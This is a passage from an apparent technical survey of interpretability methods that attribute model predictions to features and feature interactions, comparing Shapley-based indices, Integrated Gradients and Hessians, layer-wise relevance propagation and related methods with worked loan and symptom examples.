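| Banzhaf interaction | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 117.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | 5 | −5 | −5 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
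| n-Shapley (n = 2) | 5 | −5 | −5 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both add up to 60, and they treat the first two coefficients (10 points for income and 20 for income and record) identically. They differ only in how they share out the triple, where Faith-Shap gives each pair 5 points more than Shapley-Taylor does and each feature 5 points less.

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values match here only because there are three features. For an AND of four features worth 60 points, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 10 to each pair, Faith-Shap gives −12 and 18, and n-Shapley values give −15 and 20. Each method's scores add up to 60.

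### Which split is better?

On the loan rule, Faith-Shap fits the model better overall. It is off by 5 points on each of the six masked inputs with one or two features, and its R² over all eight inputs is 0.95. Shapley-Taylor is exact for inputs with at most one feature but 10 points too high for those with two, and its R² is 0.91.

But Faith-Shap has a serious drawback for the applicant, who would read that savings count for −5 even though they never lower anyone's score under the loan rule. The −5 compensates for the 15 points that Faith-Shap gives to each pair containing savings, and makes sense only as part of the whole sum. Shapley-Taylor gives savings alone 0, which is what they are worth to an applicant with nothing else. Both indices also report an interaction between record and savings, although the two together are worth nothing without an income.

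Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley-Taylor gives too much weight to nearly empty inputs. In their example, 11 people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and friction removes 0.2 units for every pair. A team of five earns 3 units, but the full team earns nothing because friction among its 55 pairs removes all 11 units. Nobody earns anything alone, so Shapley-Taylor gives every person 0. The values for the pairs must then add up to the full team's total of 0, so each pair also gets 0. The explanation is the same as for a task that always earns nothing. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the payoff.

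A majority vote causes the opposite problem. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least two of three features, and the output is 1 for approval. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of 0, although nobody is approved without having two of the features. The same objection applies to Faith-Shap, which gives 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, as if the rule were additive. Shapley-Taylor instead gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair.

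If efficiency is not essential, one can instead use *Faith-Banzhaf*, which weights all masked inputs equally in the fit. Its approximation is the shortened Fourier sum from the previous section, which doesn't quite reach the applicant's 60 points but has the smallest average squared error of any explanation with only single features and pairs.

I would not call any of these indices the correct one, because the choice depends on what an applicant wants to know, and the axioms don't determine that. Shapley-Taylor suits questions about building up from the baseline, and Faith-Shap suits predicting what the model does when some features are missing.

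### When the indices agree

The disagreement disappears if the model has no interactions above the chosen order. A *generalized additive model* of order n is a sum of functions that each use at most n features. At order 1 it is a sum of curves, one per feature, which people can plot and read. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n give the same scores for such a model, namely the values of its component functions at the case being explained. The loan rule has no interactions above order 3, so at that order all three indices return the original 10, 20 and 30.

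The theorem holds for value functions that average over the data in either of two ways. The average can draw the missing features without regard to the values of the known ones, or it can condition on those values if the features are independent.

When features are dependent, the conditional average can create interactions that the model lacks, as it did for f = x₁ + x₂ in the previous section. With the same correlation of 0.5, the Shapley values for a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 are 2.5 and −0.5, instead of the 2 and 0 that independent features would give.

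Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the result in practice by training an additive model without interactions on the Folktables Travel dataset and estimating its Shapley values with standard software. When plotted against the feature's value, the estimates fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

If Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap disagree at order 2, the theorem implies that the value function contains interactions of order three or more. Many ordinary models have such interactions. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments, a random forest that predicted income relied on interactions of very high order, as did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking up the most similar cases in the training data. Despite its many interactions, the nearest-neighbour classifier tended to be less accurate than the additive model. It is also easy to explain by showing the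 similar cases. A long list of interactions can therefore be a poor way to describe a model that is easy to understand.

Estimation error can also look like an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard pattern, whose only effect is one interaction of known order. When they averaged over too few data samples, false lower-order effects appeared. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. With up to a million samples, they could detect a seven-way interaction reliably but could not measure it precisely.

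### What a negative interaction means

A negative score for a pair suggests that the two features are partly redundant, as fever and cough are under the OR rule, but it can also have another explanation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) illustrates this with two cases that also apply to the fever and cough rules. Suppose each symptom is independently present in half of all patients, and v(S) is an average over patients.

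- *OR rule, patient with both symptoms.* The average risk is 60. It is 80 if we know about the fever, 80 if we know about the cough, and 80 if we know about both. The interaction is 80 − 80 − 80 + 60 = −20.
- *AND rule, patient with a fever but no cough.* The average risk is 20. It is 40 if we know about the fever, 0 if we know that there is no cough, and 0 if we know both. The interaction is 0 − 40 − 0 + 20 = −20.

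Under OR, either symptom can substitute for the other, while under AND, the missing cough removes the effect of the fever. The interaction is −20 in both cases, even though a doctor might treat the two patients very differently.

The single-feature scores do differ between the cases. Fever and cough score +20 each under OR, while under AND the fever scores +20 and the absence of a cough scores −20. The scores also depend on the baseline. Against a baseline patient with no symptoms, all the scores in the AND case are zero, because masking a cough that isn't there changes nothing.

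Oh turns this comparison into a set of labels. For each feature, the method replaces parts of the case with values from randomly drawn training cases and averages three effects:

- A, the effect of adding the feature to a random case
- B, the effect of the feature when the rest of the explained case is present
- C, the effect of the rest of the explained case without the feature

The interaction is D = B − A. The method then applies the following rules in order, with a threshold for the smallest effect that the user considers relevant:

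| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both negligible |
| Standalone | D is negligible, or small compared with A and B |
| Reversed | A and B have opposite signs, and neither is negligible |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D |
| Gated | everything else |

For the fever, A = 20, B = 0 and D = −20 under both OR and AND. Under OR, the cough alone raises the risk by C = 20, so the fever is redundant. Under AND, the rest of the case lowers the risk by 20, so the fever is gated.

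Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on artificial data with known rules. The method correctly labelled 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. A comparison method that used only a feature's own score and its pair score inevitably labelled none of them correctly, because those two numbers can be identical in both situations. Oh's rules were about as accurate overall when applied to n-Shapley values of order 2, so reading a pair's score together with the scores of the other features recovers most of what the pair's score leaves out.

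The labels also distinguish features with similar Shapley values. On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of features whose Shapley values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of the pairs had different labels. The labels depend on the relevance threshold, though. They matched the labels computed from the true rule in 95% of cases when the threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but in only 60–70% when it was a hundredth.

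Redundancy can also produce a positive interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained a random forest that predicted house prices. When a predicted price was below average, the features' own scores were negative, and most of the influential pairs had positive scores. The features overlapped, so adding up their separate effects would have lowered the prediction too far. A pair's score points to redundancy when its sign is opposite to that of both members' scores.

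Even that pattern has exceptions, especially in language. Tsai and colleagues explained a model that classified film reviews from their first two sentences. In one review, whose writer "never forgot" the film, each of those two words counted against the review, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.818. Together the words are praise, but the sign pattern alone would suggest that they repeat the same complaint.

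## Using derivatives: Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians and Taylor expansions

All the indices in the previous section require the model's outputs on many masked inputs. For neural networks, the training software can also compute the derivative of the output with respect to every input feature at once, with roughly as much computation as one model run.

### Integrated Gradients

The derivative at the input is a poor attribution by itself because it describes the effect of tiny changes, which may be very small when the network's prediction is already near certain. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead adds up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input.

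Let x be the input and b the baseline. Move all features together along a straight line, so that the position is b + α(x − b) as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

Σ over i of (x_i − b_i) × ∂f/∂x_i.

Each term is one feature's share of the change at that point of the path. Adding up feature i's shares over the whole path gives its attribution:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

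The integral of a rate of change is the total change, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). This is the efficiency property, which papers on gradient methods usually call completeness.

Suppose f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α at the point (α, α) on the straight path from baseline to input, so IG₁ = ∫₀¹ α dα = ½. By symmetry, x₂ also gets ½.

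For the loan rule, 10x₁ + 20x₁x₂ + 30x₁x₂x₃, Integrated Gradients gives 30 points to income, 20 to the record and 10 to savings, the same as the Shapley values. Replacing x₁ with x₁² throughout changes no applicant's score, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the Shapley values stay the same. But Integrated Gradients now gives 38.3, 14.2 and 7.5, because it divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of x₁²x₂. So the method depends on the model's behaviour at values between the baseline and the input, such as half a steady income, which no applicant has.

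*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) connects the equal split to Integrated Gradients. It divides each feature's move from baseline to input into equal steps, then divides each Möbius coefficient by giving every step its own Shapley value. The share of x₁²x₂ that goes to x₁ is half with one step per feature and 0.58 with two, and it approaches the two thirds given by Integrated Gradients as the steps become finer. On a German credit dataset, the method ranked the features differently from the equal split in 12.3% of cases.

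### Integrated Hessians

An attribution of ½ for x₁ does not reveal that x₁ is useless without x₂. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that IG_i is itself a function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can explain it too. Their method, Integrated Hessians, calculates how much feature j contributed to feature i's attribution. They write this number as Γ_ij. (The Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives.)

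For f = x₁x₂ the calculation takes two steps:

1. At any input (x₁, x₂), the attribution of x₁ is x₁ × ∫₀¹ αx₂ dα = x₁x₂/2.
2. This is again a product of the two features, so Integrated Gradients splits it equally, with x₁x₂/4 for each.

At (1, 1), Γ₁₁ and Γ₁₂ are therefore both ¼, and by symmetry so are Γ₂₁ and Γ₂₂. The general formula for two different features is

Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

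The self term Γ_ii has the same form plus an integral of the first derivative. Applying completeness twice shows that the terms for feature i add up to IG_i, and that all the terms together add up to f(x) − f(b).

Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as the feature's main effect, after subtracting its interactions. This interpretation fails for x₁x₂. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), neither feature has any effect alone, since f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 0. The Möbius coefficients are therefore 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, but Integrated Hessians assigns half of the output to main effects and only half to the interaction.

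### Synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, identified this leak and proposed a standard for detecting others. They define the *synergy function* of a set S as the Möbius coefficient m(S), treated as a function of the input with the baseline fixed. For 5 + 2x₁² + sin x₂ + 3x₁x₂² and a baseline of zero, the synergy functions are the four terms.

Their first theorem concerns methods that score every group of features. Only the synergy functions meet these four conditions:

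- The scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- A group scores zero if the model ignores any of its features.
- If a group scores zero for one model, adding that model to another leaves the group's score for the other unchanged.
- A group scores zero if changing its features has no effect while all other features are at the baseline.

The theorem assumes that the baseline represents absence, but it does not require a differentiable model. Integrated Hessians violates the last condition for the function x₁x₂, giving x₁ alone a score of ¼.

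A method that scores only single features and pairs must also divide larger synergies among those scores. Another of their theorems covers *analytic* functions, which equal their Taylor series. If a method is linear, and its scores for a function's successive Taylor approximations approach its scores for the function itself, then the way it divides single products of powers, such as x₁²x₂, determines all its other scores. Integrated Gradients is the only such method for single features that divides these products in proportion to the exponents. The theorem makes choosing a method much simpler, but the rule for dividing products must still be chosen.

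Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest two repairs. *Augmented Integrated Hessians* first gives single features and pairs their own synergies in full, and applies Integrated Hessians only to what is left. *Sum of Powers* also gives them their own synergies, and divides larger ones only among pairs, in proportion to the pair's exponents. Applied to the loan rule, the three methods give:

| Method | Income | Record | Savings | Income and record | Income and savings | Record and savings |
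|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 18.3 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Sum of Powers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 60. Sum of Powers matches the Shapley-Taylor index here because every exponent in the loan rule is 1.

### Fourteen methods as one Taylor series

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) derive the same coefficients by expanding the model as a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant times powers of differences such as (x₁ − b₁), and we assign it to the set of features that appear in it. Masking any of those features makes its difference zero, which makes the whole term zero. With only the features in T present, the output is therefore the sum of the terms whose sets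 lie inside T. As we saw earlier, only the Möbius coefficients add up in this way for every T, so the Taylor terms assigned to a set S must add up to m(S).

Attribution methods then differ only in how they share out the terms. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its features, and Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. Occlusion, which masks one feature at a time, gives the whole term to every feature in it. Under occlusion, the loan applicant's scores are the losses of 60, 50 and 30 points calculated earlier, which add up to 140 instead of 60. Occluding whole patches of an image is worse, because it can credit a pixel with an interaction among other pixels.

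Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by its derivative. Users take the derivatives at the input, where they already include interactions and give the applicant 60, 50 and 30. Deng and colleagues describe the method as keeping only the linear single-feature terms, which would be true if users took the derivatives at the baseline, giving 10, 0 and 0.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, credit each term only to the features that appear in it, and allocate each term exactly once. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these principles but can give different scores, so the principles do not determine a unique method either.

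The account also requires the Taylor series to converge to the model's output at the input, and many common networks have no such series. For most of the methods that pass scores back layer by layer, the proofs cover only individual layers. In a numerical check of seven methods on a small network trained on handwritten digits, the formulas matched the actual attributions to within 2.7%. However, the formulas included only first- and second-order terms, and the baseline was a randomly perturbed copy of the input. The baseline was probably close to the input, which makes higher-order terms small, so the check is weak evidence about those terms.

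### Networks without curvature

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z for positive z. The graph of such a network's function consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so the second derivative is zero on every piece and undefined at the creases.

For example, 80 × ReLU(fever + cough − 1) matches the AND rule whenever fever and cough are each 0 or 1. All 80 points come from the interaction between the two symptoms, but sampling second derivatives along the path gives only zeros.

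Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), without retraining. Softplus rounds off the crease, and a larger β makes the bend sharper. The second derivative becomes a bump at the crease that gets taller and narrower as β grows but always has an area of 1. With a very sharp softplus, Integrated Hessians gives the fever–cough pair about 28 of the 80 points and each symptom about 26. For the formula 80 × fever × cough, which has the same outputs for every yes/no patient, it gives the pair 40 and each symptom 20. Smoothing therefore recovers an interaction, but its size still depends on the model's outputs for inputs between yes and no.

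A narrow bump is also easy to miss between sampling points. For a one-layer network with d features, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to dβ²/ε. A smaller β makes the network smoother, so it needs fewer points, but also moves it further from the original network. In their experiments, fewer than 300 points were enough, and about 50 often sufficed.

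With k points, scoring all pairs takes on the order of k × d² passes through the network, compared with 2^d × d² for exact Shapley interactions. Janizek and colleagues did not go beyond pairs. Higher-order interactions still take a lot of computation, because a third application of Integrated Gradients would need third derivatives, and a network with 500 features has 20.7 million triples.

### The 2021 experiments

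The first demonstration used a small network trained on XOR. The network's output is the same with both features on as with both off, and Integrated Gradients gives zeros in both cases. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases. With both features on, each self term is 5.48 and each cross term is −5.48. Second derivatives at the input alone would not show this, because the network is flat at all four possible inputs.

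To test the accuracy of Integrated Hessians, Janizek and colleagues generated data with 10 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They trained a network whose predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the outcome. Then they scrambled the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how fast its error grew. Across five types of interaction, Integrated Hessians beat four faster or simpler methods and did about as well as the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. It was also far more practical than those two indices, since even a rough sampling estimate of the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 cases with 500 features would have taken about 1,000 hours. Because the data contained only pairwise interactions, the experiment could not test how well the method handles higher-order ones.

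DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified film reviews with 91% accuracy, while a simpler network reached 82%. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive and the simpler network classified it as negative, each with about 98% confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network. In a model trained on 12,362 measurements of drug pairs in leukaemia cells, Integrated Hessians found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which outside data confirmed.

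### A dispute over sentiment scores

A rival method, Archipelago, did much better than Integrated Hessians on film reviews. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu built it from two parts in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*. ArchDetect measures the interaction between each pair of features twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them masked, and averages the squares of the two results. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups. ArchAttribute scores a group I by v(I) − v(∅), the change in output when only that group is present.

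Tsang and colleagues compared each method's scores for phrases with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases, using only the highest and lowest tenth of scores. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. For example, Integrated Hessians gives positive scores to pairs of negative words in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie".

Janizek and colleagues object that ArchAttribute measures the total effect of a group, while Integrated Hessians measures only the part that goes beyond its members' separate effects. Under the OR rule, fever and cough together add 80 points to the risk, but their interaction is −80. "Bad" and "awful" overlap in the same way, so their total effect is negative but their interaction is positive. People had rated the total negativity of each phrase. Integrated Gradients, summed over the words in a phrase, reached 0.737 without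 modelling interactions.

I think the objection is right. The result also provides little evidence about faithfulness, because a model that relies on the wrong words should get an explanation that people disagree with. Tsang and colleagues openly aim for explanations that are consistent with what people already believe.

The loan rule shows another problem. Every pair of features interacts in at least one of ArchDetect's two settings, so Archipelago merges all three features into one group worth 60 points. If the analyst raises the threshold until only the strongest pair remains, income and record get 30 points as a group, savings get 0, and the other 30 points are not assigned to any feature.

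### Second derivatives in large language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, or HETA, scores how much each earlier token influenced the next one. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the formula

score of token i = M_i × (½ S_i + ½ K_i).

M_i measures how strongly the model's attention links token i to the prediction, and these values add up to 1. S_i measures curvature, the size of the second derivatives of the next token's log-probability. K_i measures how much the predicted probabilities change when token i is masked.

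HETA gives one score per token and no scores for pairs. Pramanik and colleagues avoid computing the full Hessian by multiplying it by random vectors. But their estimate of S_i uses only token i's own coordinates, so it omits the second derivatives that link two tokens, which are the only nonzero ones for x₁x₂. Interactions do affect K_i, as they affect occlusion scores, but K_i does not show which tokens interact. HETA's scores are also never negative, so they do not distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it.

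On a test of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. With Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 9.9 and 1.55. The test measures how perturbing the input according to a method's attribution scores shifts the model's output, which is close to what K_i already measures.

Pramanik and colleagues also report how much more of the total score falls on relevant text than on irrelevant text. By their definition this difference cannot exceed 1, but they report values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, which are impossible to interpret as defined. HETA is also slow and needs a lot of memory. For Llama, Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

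### Meta-attributions

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, also explain attributions, but without second derivatives. They keep feature i present, mask different sets of the other features, and recompute i's attribution each time. These attributions form a new value function. Feature j's Shapley value in this function is the *meta-attribution* of j to i. The individual effect of i is its attribution when all other features are masked.

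When Integrated Gradients is applied to x₁x₂, the attribution of x₁ is 0 if x₂ is masked and ½ if x₂ is present. So x₁ has an individual effect of 0, and x₂ contributes ½ to the attribution of x₁. The same holds with x₁ and x₂ swapped, so the leak is gone. Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding the contributions in both directions gives Sum of Powers when the underlying method is Integrated Gradients, and the Shapley-Taylor index when it is the Shapley value.

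One input's contribution to another's attribution can differ from the contribution in the other direction. For x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1), x₁ contributes ⅔ to the attribution of x₂, while x₂ contributes only ⅓ to that of x₁. As before, the difference comes from the exponents. Meta-attributions add up to the attribution they explain, but this is useful only if that attribution is sound. With Gradient × Input, the meta-attributions in this example add up to 4, although the output is 2.

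Baniecki and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They combined four photographs in a grid, named the objects in the text, and measured how much of the explanation linked each word to the right photograph. With four objects, a standard method called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25, no better than chance, and its meta-attribution version scored 0.84. Grad-ECLIP cannot link particular words to particular patches, so a fairer comparison is with two existing methods for pairs, which scored 0.79 and 0.86. The best meta-attribution scored 0.90.

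Avoiding second derivatives means having to run the model on many masked inputs again. Baniecki and colleagues compute exact values for fewer than 20 features and use sampling for longer texts. They also applied meta-attributions to the language model Gemma 3, where the method found links such as the one between "honey" and "butter" in a question about a vegan recipe. They call this part a qualitative showcase on a few prompts and did not measure how faithful the scores were.

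## Reading interactions from a network's layers and weights

Masking and derivatives treat a network as one function from input to output. If the network's files are available, other methods can use its layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer below. Some of these methods pass a prediction back through the layers one at a time, while others look for interactions in the weights alone.

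### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes a network's output among its input features. The output unit starts with a *relevance* equal to the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, until the relevance reaches the input features. The main requirement is *conservation*, meaning that the relevances in every layer must add up to the output.

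The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If a_i is the value of unit i and w_ik is the weight from unit i to unit k, then unit i receives from unit k

R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk,

where the sum runs over all units that feed into k. Unit i's own relevance is the total it receives from the layer above.

A small network with three hidden units reproduces the loan rule for every yes/no applicant:

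- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- output = 10h₁ + 20h₂ + 30h₃

For the applicant with all three features, each hidden unit equals 1 and the output is 60. The backward pass has two steps:

1. The 60 points divide into 10 for h₁, 20 for h₂ and 30 for h₃.
2. h₁ passes its 10 points to income. h₂ passes 10 each to income and record, and h₃ passes 10 to each of the three features.

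Income gets 30, the record 20 and savings 10. These are the Shapley values, computed with one backward pass instead of eight model runs. But this match depends on how we treat the biases, the constants −1 and −2. If a bias counts as an input of its own, the inputs of h₂ contribute 1, 1 and −1, so h₂ passes 20 points to income, 20 to the record and −20 to the bias. With the same treatment of h₃, the features get 60, 50 and 30, which are the occlusion scores. Both versions conserve the total once the biases' shares are included.

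Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique result nor a meaningful one. Suppose a hidden unit in another lending model receives 30 points from a steady income and −10 from an existing debt, and has 20 points of relevance to pass back. Four published rules divide those points differently:

| Rule | Divides relevance in proportion to | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
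| Basic | contributions | 30 | −10 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | contributions, after doubling positive weights | 24 | −4 |
| z⁺ | positive contributions only | 20 | 0 |
| w² | squared weights | 18 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 20, but the debt counts against the applicant, in the applicant's favour or not at all, depending on the rule.

### One Taylor expansion per unit

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a reason to prefer some rules to others. We could explain a whole network with a Taylor expansion around a *root point*, a nearby input for which the output is zero, but finding one for a deep network takes a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate small expansion for each unit. It treats the unit's relevance as a function of the values in the layer below, chooses a root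 point for that function, and gives each lower unit its first-order term in the expansion.

The choice of root point determines the rule. If the inputs can be any real numbers, choosing the nearest root gives the w² rule. In the lending example, this root is an applicant with 0.4 steady incomes and 1.2 debts, and the debt gets its 2 points because it is compared with 1.2 debts. If inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU layer, searching only among allowed values gives the z⁺ rule. Here the root is an applicant with a third of a steady income and one debt. A third rule, for pixels, uses the darkest and brightest allowed values.

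Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network with one hidden layer, trained on images of two handwritten digits side by side to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. With the w² and pixel rules, the pixel scores added up to the output and were never negative, as the theory predicts. With a Taylor expansion of the whole network, the scores left a large fraction of the output unaccounted for. These two properties are a weak test because, as Montavon and colleagues note, spreading the output evenly over all pixels would also satisfy them, as would assigning all of it to the first pixel.

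In practice, analysts choose rules by layer type. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used one rule for a network's final, fully connected layer and another for the convolutional layers below it. Two analysts with the same network can therefore get different scores if they choose different rules.

All these expansions keep only first-order terms. Montavon and colleagues drop the higher-order terms for simplicity, because most of them are interactions between several pixels, which are harder to redistribute. Ordinary LRP therefore gives scores only for single features.

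### Pairs of features from two inputs

Interactions are easier to recover when the output is a product. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) presents BiLRP, a method that explains why a network rates two inputs as similar. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

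Suppose the first entry is 2 for one photograph of a bird and 4 for another, so it adds 8 to the similarity. LRP traces the 2 back to the beak (1.5) and the wing (0.5) in the first photograph, and the 4 entirely to the beak in the second. Multiplying these scores splits the 8 into 6 for the two beaks and 2 for the first bird's wing with the second bird's beak. BiLRP repeats this for every entry and adds up the scores for each pair, which takes 2h LRP passes for h entries. If the network has no biases, the scores add up to the similarity.

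Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and compared similarities computed at different layers. For photographs of faces, the similarity at layer 31, the last before the classifier, came mainly from the eyes or nose, while at layer 17 it came from more of the face. After inspecting these maps, they suspected that the top layer had discarded details needed to tell people apart. To test this without relying on visual judgment, they trained simple classifiers to recognise 605 people from each layer's output. Accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31.

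BiLRP can also reveal when similarity comes from the wrong features. In video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which did not move. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses BiLRP to explain similarities between the representations that networks learn.

The results depend on γ, the setting that strengthens positive weights. In an artificial task where the right answer was known, the best value was small but not zero. For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues set γ to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0 in successive groups of layers, but they had no known answer to check these values against. BiLRP pairs each feature of one input only with features of the other. If an entry depends on a dog's ears and eyes together, LRP still divides it between them.

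### Walks through a graph network

Graph neural networks take as input nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. Each layer uses the edges again, and their strengths multiply across layers, so a network with three layers can contain interactions among three edges.

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presented GNN-LRP, which explains a prediction by scoring *walks*, sequences of nodes with one node for each stage of the network. In a graph of a sentence's grammar, a walk might lead from "not" to "bad" and stay there. To score a walk, GNN-LRP passes relevance back only through the walk's node at each layer.

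To test GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues started with an empty graph and added nodes in the order that each explanation predicted would raise the output fastest. The score was the average output along the way. They treated VGG-16 as a graph of 14 by 14 image positions, and got these scores:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Walks, with γ set for robustness | 14.04 |
| Single nodes, ordinary LRP | 13.18 |
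| Walks, γ = 0 | 12.03 |
| Random order | 7.90 |

Walks gave the best results, but the choice of γ mattered more than using walks instead of nodes. On a network that classified the sentiment of sentences, a method that searches for important edges scored slightly higher than GNN-LRP, 20.23 to 20.05. GNN-LRP did better on the same network at the reverse task, removing nodes while changing the output as little as possible.

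The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. A network with three layers and 20 nodes, all connected, has 20⁴ = 160,000 walks, and each needs its own backward pass. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds the walks with the largest relevance without computing them all. The relevance of a walk through individual units is a product of one factor per step, so the best way to continue from a given unit doesn't depend on the route that led there. The algorithm therefore stores only one best continuation for each unit, and the time it takes to find the first walk grows in proportion to depth. Since factors can be negative, the algorithm ranks walks by absolute size and then selects the positive ones.

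This search is exact for walks through units, but people usually want walks through whole nodes, such as atoms or words. A node contains many units, and many weak paths through them can add up to one strong walk. The search is therefore only approximate for walks through nodes, although Xiong and colleagues found the error negligible in their experiments.

### From walks to logical conditions

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) connects walks, which are ordered sequences of nodes, to Möbius coefficients, which belong to sets of features. Let v(S) be the total relevance of all walks that stay within the features in S. The Möbius coefficient of v for S is then the total relevance of the walks that visit every feature in S and no others. This is because each walk within a set T visits exactly the features of one subset of T, so the totals for all subsets of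 T add up to v(T).

However, this value function comes from the propagation rules, not from running the model on masked inputs, so changing γ can change the interactions even though the model stays the same. Schnake and colleagues also allow coefficients computed by masking, which avoids this problem but needs more model runs.

Symbolic XAI scores a condition written with AND and NOT by adding up the coefficients of all sets that meet it. For the loan applicant, {income} and {income, record} meet the condition "income and not savings", so it scores 10 + 20 = 30. "Income and record" scores 20 + 30 = 50. AND and NOT together can express any logical condition, unlike AND and OR.

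For the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary LRP gives high scores to both "not" and "bad". Symbolic XAI gives a high score to the two words together and low scores to either word without the other. In a model that classifies facial expressions, by contrast, the mouth without the eyes contributed more than the mouth and eyes together.

The answer still depends on which condition the user asks about. Someone who asks only about "income and record" gets 50 and does not learn that 30 of those points also require savings. Symbolic XAI can instead search for the condition that correlates best with the coefficients. To reduce computation, Schnake and colleagues calculate coefficients only for sets of up to four features, so the search ignores any larger interaction.

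### Finding interactions in the weights alone

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which looks for interactions in the model as a whole instead of in one prediction. Its definition of an interaction is broader than the one based on Möbius coefficients. A group of features interacts unless we can write the model as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. In the loan rule, income and savings have a Möbius coefficient of 0, but they interact by this definition because savings add points only when the applicant has an income and a clean record.

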